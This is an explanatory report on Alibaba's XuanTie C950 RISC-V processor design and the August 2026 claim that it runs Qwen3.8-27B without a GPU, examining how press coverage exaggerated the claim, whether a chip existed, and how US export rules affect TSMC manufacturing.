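# Alibaba's XuanTie C950 processor and the claim that it runs the Qwen3.8-27B model locally

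## The August 2026 announcement and the terms needed to read it

The XuanTie C950 is a processor that the Chinese technology company Alibaba designed mainly for servers. It uses RISC-V, an open instruction set, which is a published list of processor commands that anyone may implement without a licence fee. Alibaba also develops Qwen, a family of large language models. On 18 August 2026, its XuanTie team announced that the C950 runs one of these models, Qwen3.8-27B, at 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. Models of this size usually run on graphics processors (GPUs). Within a week, Chinese and English-language outlets were describing a 64-core chip, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, that had run the model without a GPU.

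### What the XuanTie team announced

An early and detailed account is ITBear's *玄铁RISC-V处理器助力Qwen3.8-27B 高效适配 推动大模型多场景落地应用*, which the Chinese technology site posted at 11:38 on 18 August, giving its source only as "the internet". ITBear reported that the C950, "in a 64-core configuration", runs Qwen3.8-27B at 30 tokens per second and produces the first token within 1.9 seconds. It also reported that Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a far larger model with 2.4 trillion parameters, reached 7.2 tokens per second on "the same hardware". ITBear left out the wait for that model's first token, which the XuanTie team put at 8.5 seconds.

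Both the processor and the model were public before the August announcement. Alibaba had unveiled the C950 on 24 March at its own RISC-V conference, as CnTechPost reported in *Alibaba unveils flagship RISC-V chip XuanTie C950 to meet surging AI demand* (2026). In *阿里达摩院发布RISC-V CPU玄铁C950 原生支持千亿参数大模型*, 李 (2026) reported from the event in Shanghai that the C950 "natively supports" models with hundreds of billions of parameters. The August announcement added specific speeds and a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, which the Qwen team had released on 14 August, according to 吴 and 何 (2026) in *阿里开源 Qwen3.8-27B 本地实测*.

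ITBear described the XuanTie team's work as "Day 0" adaptation, a trade phrase for support that is ready on the day a model comes out. Such announcements are routine. The American chipmaker AMD told its customers that Qwen3.8-27B was ready for its processors and graphics cards "on Day 0". LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026) announces support for the 2.4-trillion-parameter model in software that serves models to many users. 钛媒体's *阿里巴巴开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B，众智FlagOS社区同步完成多芯片适配* lists nine makers, including Nvidia and Huawei, whose AI chips already ran that larger model on 13 August. The C950 announcement drew attention, however, because the processor is a CPU and because it uses RISC-V.

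### Alibaba, DAMO Academy, T-Head, XuanTie and Qwen

All five names belong to one company, Alibaba, which is based in Hangzhou. It is best known for online shopping and also runs a large cloud-computing business. Bloomberg Law's *Alibaba Unveils New Chip Design to Meet Surging Demand for AI* (2026) identifies DAMO Academy as its research arm and T-Head as its chip subsidiary. XuanTie is a family of RISC-V processors and the team behind them. By March, 李 reported, DAMO Academy had released more than ten XuanTie CPUs, which had gone into nearly a thousand products. Qwen (Qianwen in Chinese) is likewise a family of models and the team that makes them.

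Outlets disagree about which part of Alibaba the C950 comes from. Bloomberg Law and CnTechPost credit DAMO Academy, while *Alibaba's RISC-V CPU runs AI natively* (Peddie, 2026) credits T-Head. *Alibaba delivers RISC-V server chip optimized to run China's top AI models* (Sharwood, 2026) says less specifically that DAMO Academy "develops some of its chips". DAMO Academy is the safer answer because it presented the C950 in March and, as TechNode reported in *Alibaba unveils automotive RISC-V processor IP and roadmap for self-driving and robotics* (2026), was still presenting new XuanTie processors in October.

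T-Head matters here mostly because it also makes AI chips that run Qwen3.8, and reports about them are easy to confuse with the C950 announcement. In July, 陈 (2026) reported in *阿里云：真武芯片超节点已成功适配Qwen3.8* that Alibaba had linked 64 of T-Head's Zhenwu M890 chips, with 9 terabytes of memory in total, to run the 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Those are 64 separate accelerators, chips built specially for AI arithmetic, whereas the 64 in the C950 announcement is the number of processor cores. The two stories share only the model and the parent company.

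Alibaba's interest in both the processor and the model also affects how far the August figures can be trusted. According to ITBear, XuanTie and Qwen had been working together since early 2026 under the slogan "Powered by XuanTie, Qwen Inside". ITBear cited no outside tester for any of the speeds.

### The hardware terms

A processor can carry out only the commands in its instruction set. In the RISC-V instruction set, for example, the command `add x3, x1, x2` adds the numbers in storage slots x1 and x2 and puts the sum in slot x3. A program built for RISC-V will not run directly on an Intel processor, whose commands are different. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, places RISC-V outside the two dominant instruction sets, x86 (used by Intel and AMD) and Arm (used by most phones).

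RISC-V is an open list of commands, but somebody still has to design the circuits that carry them out, and that design can be a commercial product. The C950 is a commercial processor design, or "CPU IP", which a customer builds into its own chip. CNX Software's *Alibaba XuanTie C950* (2026) accordingly introduces it as a RISC-V "core".

A core is one complete processor within a chip. A laptop chip with eight cores can play a video on one while another checks spelling. C950 cores are grouped in clusters of up to eight, and the cores in each cluster share a small, fast memory called a cache. A "64-core configuration" is therefore eight full clusters, but the phrase doesn't establish whether anyone has manufactured a chip with 64 C950 cores.

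A CPU (central processing unit) has a modest number of powerful cores that handle varied work step by step. It suits tasks like working out a tax return, where each line depends on earlier ones. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at once, and it usually has its own fast memory. It suits tasks like brightening a photograph, where the same small calculation applies to millions of pixels independently.

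Running a language model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers, which suits a GPU better than ordinary CPU cores. That is why a CPU running a 27-billion-parameter model at a usable speed is news, and why the C950's designers did not rely on ordinary cores alone. According to ITBear, a matrix unit multiplies the large tables, a vector unit handles simpler operations on long rows of numbers, and the general-purpose cores control the process and handle irregular work. "Without a GPU" in the later headlines means without a separate graphics card, though the processor still has special hardware for AI.

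### The model terms

A parameter is a number that is set during training and that a model then uses in its calculations. A formula that prices a parcel at 3 times its weight plus 2 has two parameters, the 3 and the 2. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion. *Qwen3.8-27B*, a page in the documentation for the serving software vLLM, calls the model "dense", meaning that practically all of its parameters are used to produce every token. The larger model has 2.4 trillion parameters, but according to LMSYS only 95 billion are active for any one token (hence "A95B" in the name). This largely explains why the larger model is only about four times slower in the announcement, despite having almost ninety times as many parameters.

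Tokens are the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A common word is often a single token, while a longer one such as "unbelievable" might be split into "un", "believ" and "able". In English, a token averages roughly three quarters of a word, so 30 tokens per second is a little over 20 words per second.

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill, the processor works through all the tokens of the prompt together. During decode, it writes the answer, normally one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. The announcement's 30 tokens per second is a decode speed. The 1.9 seconds is the time to first token, the wait between sending the prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer, and most of that wait is normally prefill. At these rates, a 300-token answer would take about 12 seconds in all, or about 50 seconds with the larger model.

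Time to first token grows with the length of the prompt, so ITBear's figure of 1.9 seconds is hard to interpret without a prompt length, which ITBear did not give. The figure would be very good for a long document but unimpressive for a one-line question. Alauda's *Qwen3.6-27B (W8A8)*, a deployment guide for the previous model in the series, does include the token counts with its measurement, reporting an average wait of about four seconds for dialogues with about 17,500 tokens of input and 128 of output.

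The decode figure is also incomplete without the level of quantisation. Quantisation means storing a model's parameters in fewer bits, much as one might round 0.8137 to 0.81, which loses some accuracy. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, 27 billion parameters occupy 54 gigabytes. The versions for Apple computers in basecompute's *Qwen3.8-27B* take up 28 gigabytes at 8 bits and 17 gigabytes at 4 bits. Quantisation also affects speed, because a processor has to read practically all of a dense model's parameters from memory for each token it writes. Its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes it can read per second, therefore limits how fast it can write, and storing the model in a quarter of the bits cuts the reading to roughly a quarter. ITBear mentioned that XuanTie's software library supports several levels of precision but did not specify which one produced the 30 tokens per second.

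### How the wording changed as the story spread

Other outlets repeated the four figures almost unchanged, though later articles left out the two figures for the larger model. The descriptions around the figures changed a good deal. A day after its first article, the same site published ITBear's *颠覆认知！摆脱独立显卡束缚，阿里5nm RISC-V芯片成功原生跑通270亿大模型*, which credits another site, CHINAZ, and whose headline opens with a phrase meaning roughly "this overturns what you thought you knew". The Chinese site IT168 published *阿里玄铁C950成全球首款原生运行27B大模型的RISC-V服务器CPU* (钟, 2026) on 20 August. An English version, *Alibaba's RISC-V Chip Runs 27B AI Model Without a GPU* (Carter, 2026), followed on 24 August.

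| Date | Source | The 64 cores | Manufacturing | The result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 August | ITBear | "in a 64-core configuration" | Not mentioned | Reaches 30 tokens per second |
| 19 August | ITBear | As many as 64 cores inside the chip | TSMC, 5nm | A first, with no GPU and no emulation |
| 20 August | 钟 | A chip equipped with 64 cores | TSMC, 5nm | "Measured" at 30 tokens per second; a world first |
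| 24 August | Carter | "a 64-core RISC-V processor" | TSMC, 5nm | "just demonstrated" |

The change in the third column matters most because it turns a configuration, which could exist only on paper or in a simulator, into a physical processor with 64 cores. Nothing in the text of 18 August justifies that change, although ITBear's remark that the larger model ran on "the same hardware" suggests some kind of physical machine.

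钟's article also applies the word "measured" to a different claim, placing it directly before the decode speed. In ITBear's first article, a phrase meaning "verified by actual measurement" appears in a general sentence about the system staying stable in complex tasks. ITBear did not specify whether the speed came from a finished chip, a smaller test chip with the result scaled up, or a simulation of the design.

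The claim that TSMC manufactures the C950 began as a rumour. TrendForce reported in March that Alibaba described the chip as "verified on a 5nm process" (5nm refers to a generation of manufacturing technology) and did not name a manufacturing partner. Sources of the Japanese newspaper Nikkei thought that TSMC might produce it. CnTechPost had used looser wording on launch day, writing that the chip was "built on a 5nm process". By 19 August, TSMC's role was being reported as fact, although DonanımHaber's Turkish article *Alibaba, Nvidia'yı izliyor* still says the C950 is "alleged" to use TSMC's process.

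The claim to be first was another addition, and two reports seem to conflict with it. The Chinese news site 环球网 reported that at the March launch DAMO Academy presented hardware that ran models of 235 billion and 671 billion parameters smoothly. ITBear's first article names two other chips containing XuanTie processors, Jiangyuan's D20 and Rockchip's RK1828, as already running Qwen3.8-27B.

The three articles probably share a source, so their agreement on TSMC and 64 cores is weak corroboration. The pieces of 19 and 20 August list the same specifications in nearly the same order, and all three articles say that a model of this size conventionally needs 16 to 24 gigabytes of GPU memory. That range fits a 4-bit copy of the model but is far too small for a 16-bit one, so whoever first wrote it had a quantised model in mind. 钟 also credits DAMO Academy by name and dates the announcement to 19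 August, which cannot be right because ITBear had published the figures the previous morning.

Later coverage restored some caution. AInauten's *RISC-V XuanTie C950 CPU Reportedly Runs Qwen 3.8 Without a GPU* summarises a Geeky Gadgets post that cites The Stack. The headline includes "reportedly", and AInauten adds that "the catch is the numbers themselves".

The last change, from "natively" to "locally", may come from translation. The Chinese articles of 19 and 20 August use 原生, "natively", which means that the software runs directly on RISC-V instructions, without an extra program imitating another kind of processor. DonanımHaber wrote that the C950 runs the model "yerel olarak", which can mean "natively" or "locally". A reader who takes it as "locally" will understand that the model runs on the user's own machine instead of in a distant data centre, which the Chinese word does not mean.

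## Whether the C950 is a chip or a chip design

Alibaba offers the C950 as a processor core design, so a customer who wants a C950 server first has to build a chip around it. On 19 October 2026, DAMO Academy's chief scientist, Meng Jianyi, said he expected C950 servers to appear in 2027, as 网易 reported in *玄铁出货超60亿颗！达摩院补齐软硬生态，重塑RISC-V高端局！* (2026). Customers therefore could not yet buy a server with the 64-core chip described in the August headlines.

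It is less clear what the XuanTie team ran Qwen3.8-27B on. A new processor can run software in several forms before it goes on sale, and a speed figure from an early form is much less certain than one from a finished machine.

### The stages between a design and a server

Engineers write a processor design in a hardware description language, a kind of programming language for circuits. They can run the same files in a simulator, load them onto a reconfigurable chip or send them to a factory.

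| Stage | What exists | What can run | Where a speed figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Processor design | Files describing the circuits | Nothing yet | The designers' estimate |
| Software simulation | A program that imitates the processor on an ordinary computer | Any software in principle, but very slowly | A count of simulated clock cycles |
| FPGA prototype | A reconfigurable chip set up to behave like the design | An operating system and whole programs, at a fraction of the final speed | A cycle count, converted to the planned clock speed |
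| Test chip | A few real chips, often with only part of the final circuit | Whole programs at or near full speed | A direct measurement of the part that exists |
| Production chip | The chip that customers will receive | Everything | A direct measurement |
| Server on sale | The chip in a complete machine with memory and cooling | Everything | A measurement that outsiders can repeat |

Some simulators can't measure how fast a chip would run a program. QEMU, a free program that CNX Software lists among the C950's supported tools, imitates only what each instruction does. A programmer with an Intel laptop can use it to check that a C950 program gives the right answers, but how long the program takes depends on the laptop's speed.

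A cycle-accurate simulator predicts speed by tracking what each part of the processor does in every clock cycle, but it is extremely slow. At 30 tokens per second and the C950's top clock speed of 3.2 GHz, one token takes about 107 million clock cycles, or nearly 7 billion core cycles across 64 cores. If a simulator handles 100,000 core cycles per second, a plausible rate for a detailed one, simulating a single token takes about 19 hours. Engineers therefore tend to simulate a small piece of a program and calculate the rest.

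An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is much faster. It is a chip whose internal connections the user can rearrange after manufacture to make it behave like the circuit under development. A large processor core on an FPGA might run at 50 MHz, 64 times slower than at 3.2 GHz. If everything slowed down equally, 30 tokens per second would become roughly one token every two seconds. The engineers would count the clock cycles and calculate how long those cycles would take at full speed.

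This is an established method. *Bridging Simulation and Silicon* (2025) studies one such system, FireSim, alongside real RISC-V hardware. FireSim uses FPGAs in the public cloud to reproduce a design's behavior one clock cycle at a time. *FASE* (2025) also uses an FPGA to check a processor's performance, but it emulates system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system, so engineers can time a complete program before a complete operating system works on the prototype.

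When Alibaba launched an earlier XuanTie design, the 910, in 2019, *Alibaba crafts world's fastest open-source RISC-V processor yet* reported that readers should be able to try the design on a suitable FPGA once the source code was public.

Engineers use test chips to measure what they can't measure on an FPGA, such as whether a core reaches 3.2 GHz on a particular manufacturing process. Test chips are often small, since advanced manufacturing is expensive and one cluster of cores may be enough for the measurement. A production chip needs much more circuitry around the cores, and once the first samples work, a server maker still has to test them with memory, cooling and software.

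### How an earlier XuanTie core became a product

The C920, an earlier XuanTie core, has been through all of these stages. The Chinese chip company Sophgo built it into a 64-core processor, the SG2042, released in 2023. *Is RISC-V ready for High Performance Computing?* (Brown, 2025) describes this chip and its successor, the SG2044, which uses an updated version of the core. Sophgo arranged the 64 cores in each chip in sixteen clusters of four.

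By then outsiders could get hold of the hardware. *Porting and Benchmarking Chapel on Emerging RISC-V Hardware* (Henriksen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the SG2042 in a machine called the Milk-V Pioneer, which it lists with 128 gigabytes of memory and a price of about $2,200. Researchers who have used the SG2042 for work including fluid dynamics and astrophysics found that its cores were reasonably fast, but the chip could not supply them with data quickly enough.

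Much of that weakness lay in the part of the chip that Sophgo added. The SG2042 has four memory controllers, the circuits that move data between a processor and its main memory, while the newer SG2044 has 32. The cores changed much less than the rest of the chip. Brown found that on five standard scientific programs, a single SG2044 core was only 8 to 30 per cent faster than an SG2042 core, while all 64 cores together were between 1.5 and 4.9 times faster.

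A C950 customer will similarly choose how many clusters to include and how much memory bandwidth to give them, so the C950 has no single speed for running Qwen3.8-27B. The customer also has to connect the clusters, and may buy the design for those connections from another company. Arteris (2026), which sells reusable designs for connecting the parts of a chip, advertises its partnership with XuanTie as a "data highway" for high-performance RISC-V chips.

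The C920's history is a weaker guide to how long the process takes. TechRadar's *Alibaba doubles down on RISC-V architecture* dates the core's release to 2023, the same year as the SG2042. Designing and manufacturing a 64-core chip normally takes longer than the gap between those releases, so Sophgo probably had the core well before its public release. If a C950 customer had the same head start, a C950 chip could have existed in August 2026, five months after the launch.

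### Where the C950 stands

The specifications that CNX Software published in March describe a design with options that would be fixed in a manufactured chip. Each core can have any of five sizes of second-level cache, from 256 kilobytes to 3 megabytes. The shared third-level cache is optional, and the matrix unit is a separate design that the core "supports".

The list gives eight cores per cluster but no total for a chip. It also includes "5nm process" under manufacturing, which may have contributed to the idea that the C950 is a finished chip. CNX Software uses the future tense, writing that the core "will be found" in chips.

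Other outlets were less precise. Bloomberg Law used "chip design" in its headline and "a new chip" in its first sentence, though it also reported that customers could tailor the C950 to their needs. Sharwood called it a "server chip". This is common in coverage of XuanTie. TechRadar described the previous high-end core, the C930, as a new chip. The imprecision does little harm in an article about a launch, but it becomes a problem when someone attributes a measured speed to the "chip".

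Selling designs is XuanTie's normal business. Meng said in October that other companies' chips containing XuanTie processors had passed six billion units, mostly in small embedded devices. *玄铁RISC-V生态大会在沪举行,玄铁CPU已落地200多款量产芯片* (李, 2026) reports that DAMO Academy also introduced Flex at the March launch, a platform that lets chip companies modify XuanTie processors, then model and verify the result before manufacture.

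The C950 had nevertheless progressed beyond design files by March. Alibaba described it as "verified on a 5nm process", according to TrendForce. This most naturally means that a factory had made a working 5nm test chip, but it could mean only that the design had passed the software checks that precede manufacture at 5nm. Either way, the phrase refers to the core, and a test chip with one cluster, or even one core, would justify it.

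#### Nick Brown's trial

李 reported that an outside user, Nick Brown of the University of Edinburgh, was one of the first people internationally to try the C950. Brown, whose SG2044 tests appear above, presented results at the launch and called the C950 the first RISC-V processor comparable to mainstream server products. He is well qualified to judge because he has tested most commercially available RISC-V processors.

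李 did not report what Brown ran the C950 on. It may have been a test chip accessed over the internet, or an FPGA prototype. Brown's earlier work suggests a test chip, since the SG2044 study used a physical 64-core system and ran each program at realistic problem sizes, which would take a long time on an FPGA. But this is a guess, and a first look at a new core could be much more modest.

Brown works at EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, which keeps a collection of RISC-V machines for researchers. EPCC's published benchmark results for these machines cover much smaller chips, including the single-core Allwinner D1, and don't include the C950. This is only weak evidence that EPCC hasn't tested a C950, because Brown published his SG2044 results in a paper instead.

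The trial can't confirm the August figures, whatever the hardware was, because Brown presented the results more than four months before Qwen3.8-27B came out. 李's report also doesn't connect Brown with language models. The trial does show that by March somebody outside Alibaba had run programs on the C950 in some form.

#### The servers expected in 2027

Meng made his forecast at the RISC-V China Summit in Shenzhen. According to 网易, XuanTie's partners were already moving several kinds of server component towards mass production, such as networking chips and the small controllers that monitor a server's health. Complete servers based on the C950 would follow in 2027. The forecast uses the verb 亮相 ("make an appearance"), so either a trade-show demonstration or a product on sale would fulfil it. The report does not name a manufacturer or give a core count.

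A rival design was further along than the C950: the P870, a core from SiFive, an American company that also licenses RISC-V designs. The same article lists BigSky, a 32-core server that uses the P870, among the year's events. BigSky went into limited deployment on 24 August so that developers could move software to it and test the system. The article's entry for the C950 is the March launch of a "CPU IP" product.

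Researchers had few large RISC-V servers to choose from in 2026. Henriksen and colleagues wrote that no RISC-V machine comparable to current x86 and Arm servers was publicly available, and they used the three-year-old SG2042 as their 64-core example.

The forecast doesn't rule out a working C950 chip in August 2026. The maker of a 2027 server would need sample chips some months before release. Those samples might well have existed by August if the server is due early in 2027, but they might not have if it is due at the end of the year.

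### What the August figures were measured on

One secondary account of the August announcement attributes the phrase "64-core target configuration" to the XuanTie team's text. ITBear's article, which is a rewrite, has only "in a 64-core configuration". ITBear could have dropped "target", or the other account could have added it.

Even if the word "target" is original, it has two possible meanings. To a chip designer, a target is what the finished product should achieve, so a "target configuration" would be a 64-core chip that someone still has to make, and the speeds would be projections. To a programmer, a target is the machine the software is meant to run on, which may already exist, as a phone does when someone writes an app for it on a laptop. The programmer's sense would be quite natural in the announcement, which was mostly about adapting software to a processor, and it would leave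 open whether the speeds were measured or projected.

That leaves three possibilities.

**The team measured the speed on a physical 64-core machine.** 钟 and Carter both say this, but they wrote after the announcement and neither identified the machine. ITBear's first article is better evidence. It says the larger model ran on "the same hardware" and the system stayed stable in "actual measurement", which isn't how people usually describe a simulation.

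The larger model's parameters also take up 1.2 terabytes even at 4 bits each, so a machine that held all of them in memory would be a substantial server, much more than a test chip on a small board. Alibaba could have built one for internal use, but it would then have had an impressive machine to show, and ITBear's article mentions none.

The phrase about measurement is also weaker evidence of a physical C950 chip than it seems. It appears in a passage about XuanTie's software library and could refer to tests on the D20 or the RK1828, the other XuanTie-based chips that already ran Qwen3.8-27B.

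**The team may have measured a smaller prototype and scaled the result up.** An eight-core cluster is a practical size for a test chip or, with more difficulty, a set of FPGAs. The team could have timed the model's calculations on one cluster and estimated the speed of eight. This fits with the March statement "verified on a 5nm process" and with servers in 2027. It would also explain why the announcement specified a configuration but didn't name a chip or server.

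If this is what happened, the result could be badly off. By Brown's figures, a program that depends heavily on memory bandwidth runs only about 12 times as fast on all 64 cores of the SG2042 as on one, so multiplying one core's speed by 64 would overestimate the chip's speed about fivefold. Testing a prototype with eight cores would not have revealed the problem either. Brown found that the SG2042 and SG2044 had very similar memory bandwidth with up to eight cores in use, and that the SG2042 levelled off only beyond that point. Decode depends on memory bandwidth in the same way. A careful team would allow for this, but would have to assume a memory system for a chip that did not exist yet.

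**The team simulated the processor.** Simulating every step of a 27-billion-parameter model would be impractical, as the 19 hours per token above suggest, but the team could simulate only part of it. According to ITBear, Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers that repeat in groups of four. Engineers could simulate one group, multiply the time by sixteen and add the few steps that happen only once per token. They could use the same method for the larger model, without needing a terabyte of memory. DAMO Academy offers customers a modelling environment as part of Flex, so it has the tools for this.

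Chip companies often estimate a design's performance in this way before they manufacture it, which is acceptable if they label the result as an estimate. ITBear's article has no such label, and its statement that the processor "achieves" the decode speed reads more naturally as a report of an actual result.

This evidence is not enough to choose between the three. The wording of the August coverage best supports the physical machine, while the scaled-up prototype best fits Meng's forecast and what Alibaba had disclosed about the C950 by then. ITBear did not give the machine's clock speed or amount of memory, which would narrow the possibilities considerably. An FPGA prototype would run at tens of megahertz and a real chip at a few gigahertz. A machine with only a few dozen gigabytes of memory could not have held the larger model.

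## The 5nm process and the report that TSMC makes it

Most of the August articles say TSMC makes the C950 on its 5nm process. Alibaba confirmed only the 5nm process, and Nikkei attributed TSMC's involvement to unnamed sources.

TSMC could well have made a small test chip. It is more doubtful that it made a 64-core chip, because under US export rules it would probably have needed a licence to make one for Alibaba. Since 19 November 2026, almost any 5nm chip that Alibaba designs has needed a licence.

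### What "5nm" means

A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Until the 1990s, the name of a manufacturing process roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off. Since then, the names have become labels for successive generations of manufacturing technology. On TSMC's 5nm process, neighbouring gates are about 50 nanometres apart.

A newer process generation fits more transistors in the same area and uses less power for the same work. TSMC advertised its 5nm process, in mass production since 2020, as fitting about 1.8 times as much logic into a given area as its 7nm process. The company also claimed either 15 per cent more speed at the same power or 30 per cent less power at the same speed. Apple's M1 laptop chip, one of the first made on the 5nm process, has 16 billion transistors on about 120 square millimetres. A server chip made on a newer process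 can have more cores and cache within the same limits on size and heat. The process has much less effect on how fast the chip can read from main memory, and that read speed limits decode speed.

One company's 5nm process differs from another's, which makes it hard to write laws that refer to nanometres. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce establishes export control framework* (2025), US rules define the "16/14 nanometer node" by reference to an engineering institute's white paper. For memory chips, US regulators used a length of 18 nanometres, then switched to the area of a memory cell and the number of bits per square millimetre. They had to correct the new figures within weeks because they had taken them from a theoretical model that didn't match the chips factories were making.

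### Why "verified on a 5nm process" doesn't mean "in production"

Engineers verify a design on a process, as Alibaba said in March it had done with the C950, by laying it out with the small standard circuits the factory supports and checking that signals arrive in time. They may then order a test chip. Factories often put several customers' test chips on one silicon wafer to share the cost, so a customer may receive only a few dozen or a few hundred chips.

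Production needs a complete chip, a set of masks costing millions of dollars, and reserved factory capacity. Alibaba's phrase covers none of this. A C950 customer could also choose a different process, but would then have to redo the layout and might not reach 3.2 GHz.

### Where TSMC's name came from

TrendForce's *Alibaba Unveils RISC-V XuanTie C950 CPU for AI Agents* (2026), published the day after the launch, cites Nikkei's sources for the view that the chip "may be produced by TSMC", but its headline makes the stronger claim "Reportedly Made by TSMC".

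The August articles that dropped the caution about the manufacturer show no sign of drawing on new information. 钟's hardware section repeats launch figures that TrendForce had relayed in March, including the 16-stage pipeline and the benchmark score of 70, so the manufacturer's name probably came from the same earlier coverage.

Nikkei's sources may have had direct knowledge or made an educated guess. TSMC would be the obvious guess, since it dominates 5nm manufacturing and Samsung is the main alternative outside China.

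### What US rules allowed before November 2026

TSMC's factories are mostly in Taiwan, but they depend on American equipment and software. Since October 2022, the United States has used this dependence to require a licence for powerful AI chips bound for China, even those made abroad.

The original test was based on performance, measured mainly by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A data-centre chip needs a licence at 4,800, or at 1,600 if its performance per unit of area is high enough. A 64-core C950 chip running at 3.2 GHz with 8-bit numbers would reach 4,800 if each core's share of the matrix units did about 2,900 operations per clock cycle, and 1,600 if it did about 980.

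A factory can't easily check such a figure. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design, and a dishonest customer can understate the performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US agency responsible for export controls, therefore relies on things that a factory can check. From 31 January 2025, a factory had to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14nm or below was a controlled data-centre chip. There were three ways to overcome the presumption:

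- The chip's designer had US approval, or came from Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries and agreed to extra reporting. Companies with headquarters or a parent in China could not qualify.
- The factory packaged the chip itself, outside China, and confirmed that it had fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company with US approval confirmed the same thing.

Alibaba could use only the last two, so the outcome depended on the transistor count. The limit was due to rise to 35 billion transistors in 2027 for chips without high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory packaged alongside the processor. DAMO Academy expects the first C950 servers that same year.

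The transistor count covers everything in the package, so splitting a processor into several pieces of silicon and packaging them together does not lower it. The count is estimated by multiplying the chip's area by the greatest transistor density the process allows. At a commonly cited density of about 170 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC's 5nm process, a chip reaches 30 billion transistors at about 176 square millimetres, the area of a square roughly 13 millimetres on a side.

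### How a 64-core C950 chip would fare

Alibaba has not given a transistor count for any C950 chip. The best comparison is the Yitian 710, a 5nm server chip that its subsidiary T-Head announced in October 2021. The Yitian 710 has 60 billion transistors and 128 cores, which are Arm rather than RISC-V. Press reports named TSMC as the manufacturer.

That is a little under half a billion transistors per core, including each core's share of the rest of the chip. A 64-core chip with the same number per core would have 30 billion, exactly at the limit.

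A C950 chip would probably have more transistors, because it also needs matrix units. The number depends heavily on the caches, whose size the customer chooses. With the largest options that CNX Software lists, the second- and third-level caches for 64 cores would need about 13 billion transistors, at the usual six per bit. With the smallest second-level cache and no third level, they would need fewer than one billion. A customer might therefore keep a 64-core chip under the limit, but only by giving up cache that a server chip normally needs.

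The table applies the Yitian 710's proportions to three possible C950 chips.

| C950 chip designed by a Chinese company | Rough transistor count | TSMC manufacture under the 2025 rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test chip with one eight-core cluster | 4 billion | No licence, if TSMC or an approved company packages it | Licence needed |
| 32 cores | 15 billion | The same | Licence needed |
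| 64 cores | 30 billion or more | Licence probably needed | Licence needed |

The middle column also assumes that the chip stays under the performance thresholds. The 32-core row matters because a "64-core configuration" could be two separately packaged 32-core chips in one server, each well below the limit. Nothing in the August coverage suggests this, however.

The rules posed little difficulty for the test chip, because one cluster has far fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC could therefore have made the chip for Alibaba in 2025 or early 2026, which fits both Alibaba's March statement and what Nikkei's sources said.

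The Yitian 710 shows that Alibaba knows how to bring a large 5nm server chip to production. It is poor evidence that Alibaba could do so again at TSMC, because T-Head announced the chip a year before the first of these US rules. The chip also has twice as many transistors as the 2025 rule permits.

### What changed in November 2026

The 2025 rule was still in force in mid-2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents it as a measure about Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that it also narrows the ways to overcome the presumption,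 depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's ultimate parent company is based.

TSMC reacted immediately. It called a halt to affected Chinese orders at 16nm and below unless the customer had a US licence, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC can no longer approve such a chip by checking its technical details. Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28nm and 40nm processes, but these are no substitute here because 30 billion transistors at 28nm would take up around 2,000 square millimetres, more than twice the area of the largest single chip a factory can normally print.

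Ordering through a foreign subsidiary is unlikely to help. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that the licence requirement for advanced chips applies to a Chinese-headquartered company wherever it operates. 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the new rule also sharply reduces the role of approved packaging companies, to stop Chinese firms from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries.

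Alibaba or a Chinese C950 customer could apply for a licence but seems unlikely to get one. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider licences case by case for some advanced chips, such as Nvidia's H200. That policy applies only to exports from the United States, so it would not cover a Chinese design shipped from Taiwan.

A company outside China that built the C950 core into its own chip might still be able to use TSMC, because the rule depends on who designed the chip. For Chinese customers, the 2027 date now looks less certain. DAMO Academy's chief scientist announced that date exactly a month before the rule took effect. If the plan depended on TSMC, the servers now need a US licence or another manufacturer.

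### How Sophgo lost TSMC

In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which designed the SG2042 and SG2044 server chips with XuanTie cores, after matching silicon in a Huawei AI processor to a chip that Sophgo had ordered. Analysts had taken the processor apart that October and found that TSMC made the silicon, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC since 2020. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

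Epoch AI notes that many of the main processing dies (pieces of silicon) in Huawei's 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, reportedly came from TSMC. In January 2025 the US government added Sophgo to its Entity List, which restricts supplies to named companies. The government announced new listings alongside the foundry rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2025).

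Sophgo lost its manufacturer over a different chip, in a dispute unrelated to XuanTie's cores, but its RISC-V server business suffered as well. A C950 customer that also designs AI accelerators would run a similar risk.

### SMIC as the alternative

China's most advanced contract chipmaker is SMIC, in Shanghai. Export controls keep it from buying the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC uses to print its finest patterns. SMIC has to print those patterns in several passes on older machines, which costs more and ruins more chips. The most advanced SMIC process known from a commercial product by the end of 2025 was N+3, used in a Huawei phone chip. Analysts who examined that chip placed N+3 between SMIC's 7nm generation and TSMC's 5nm.

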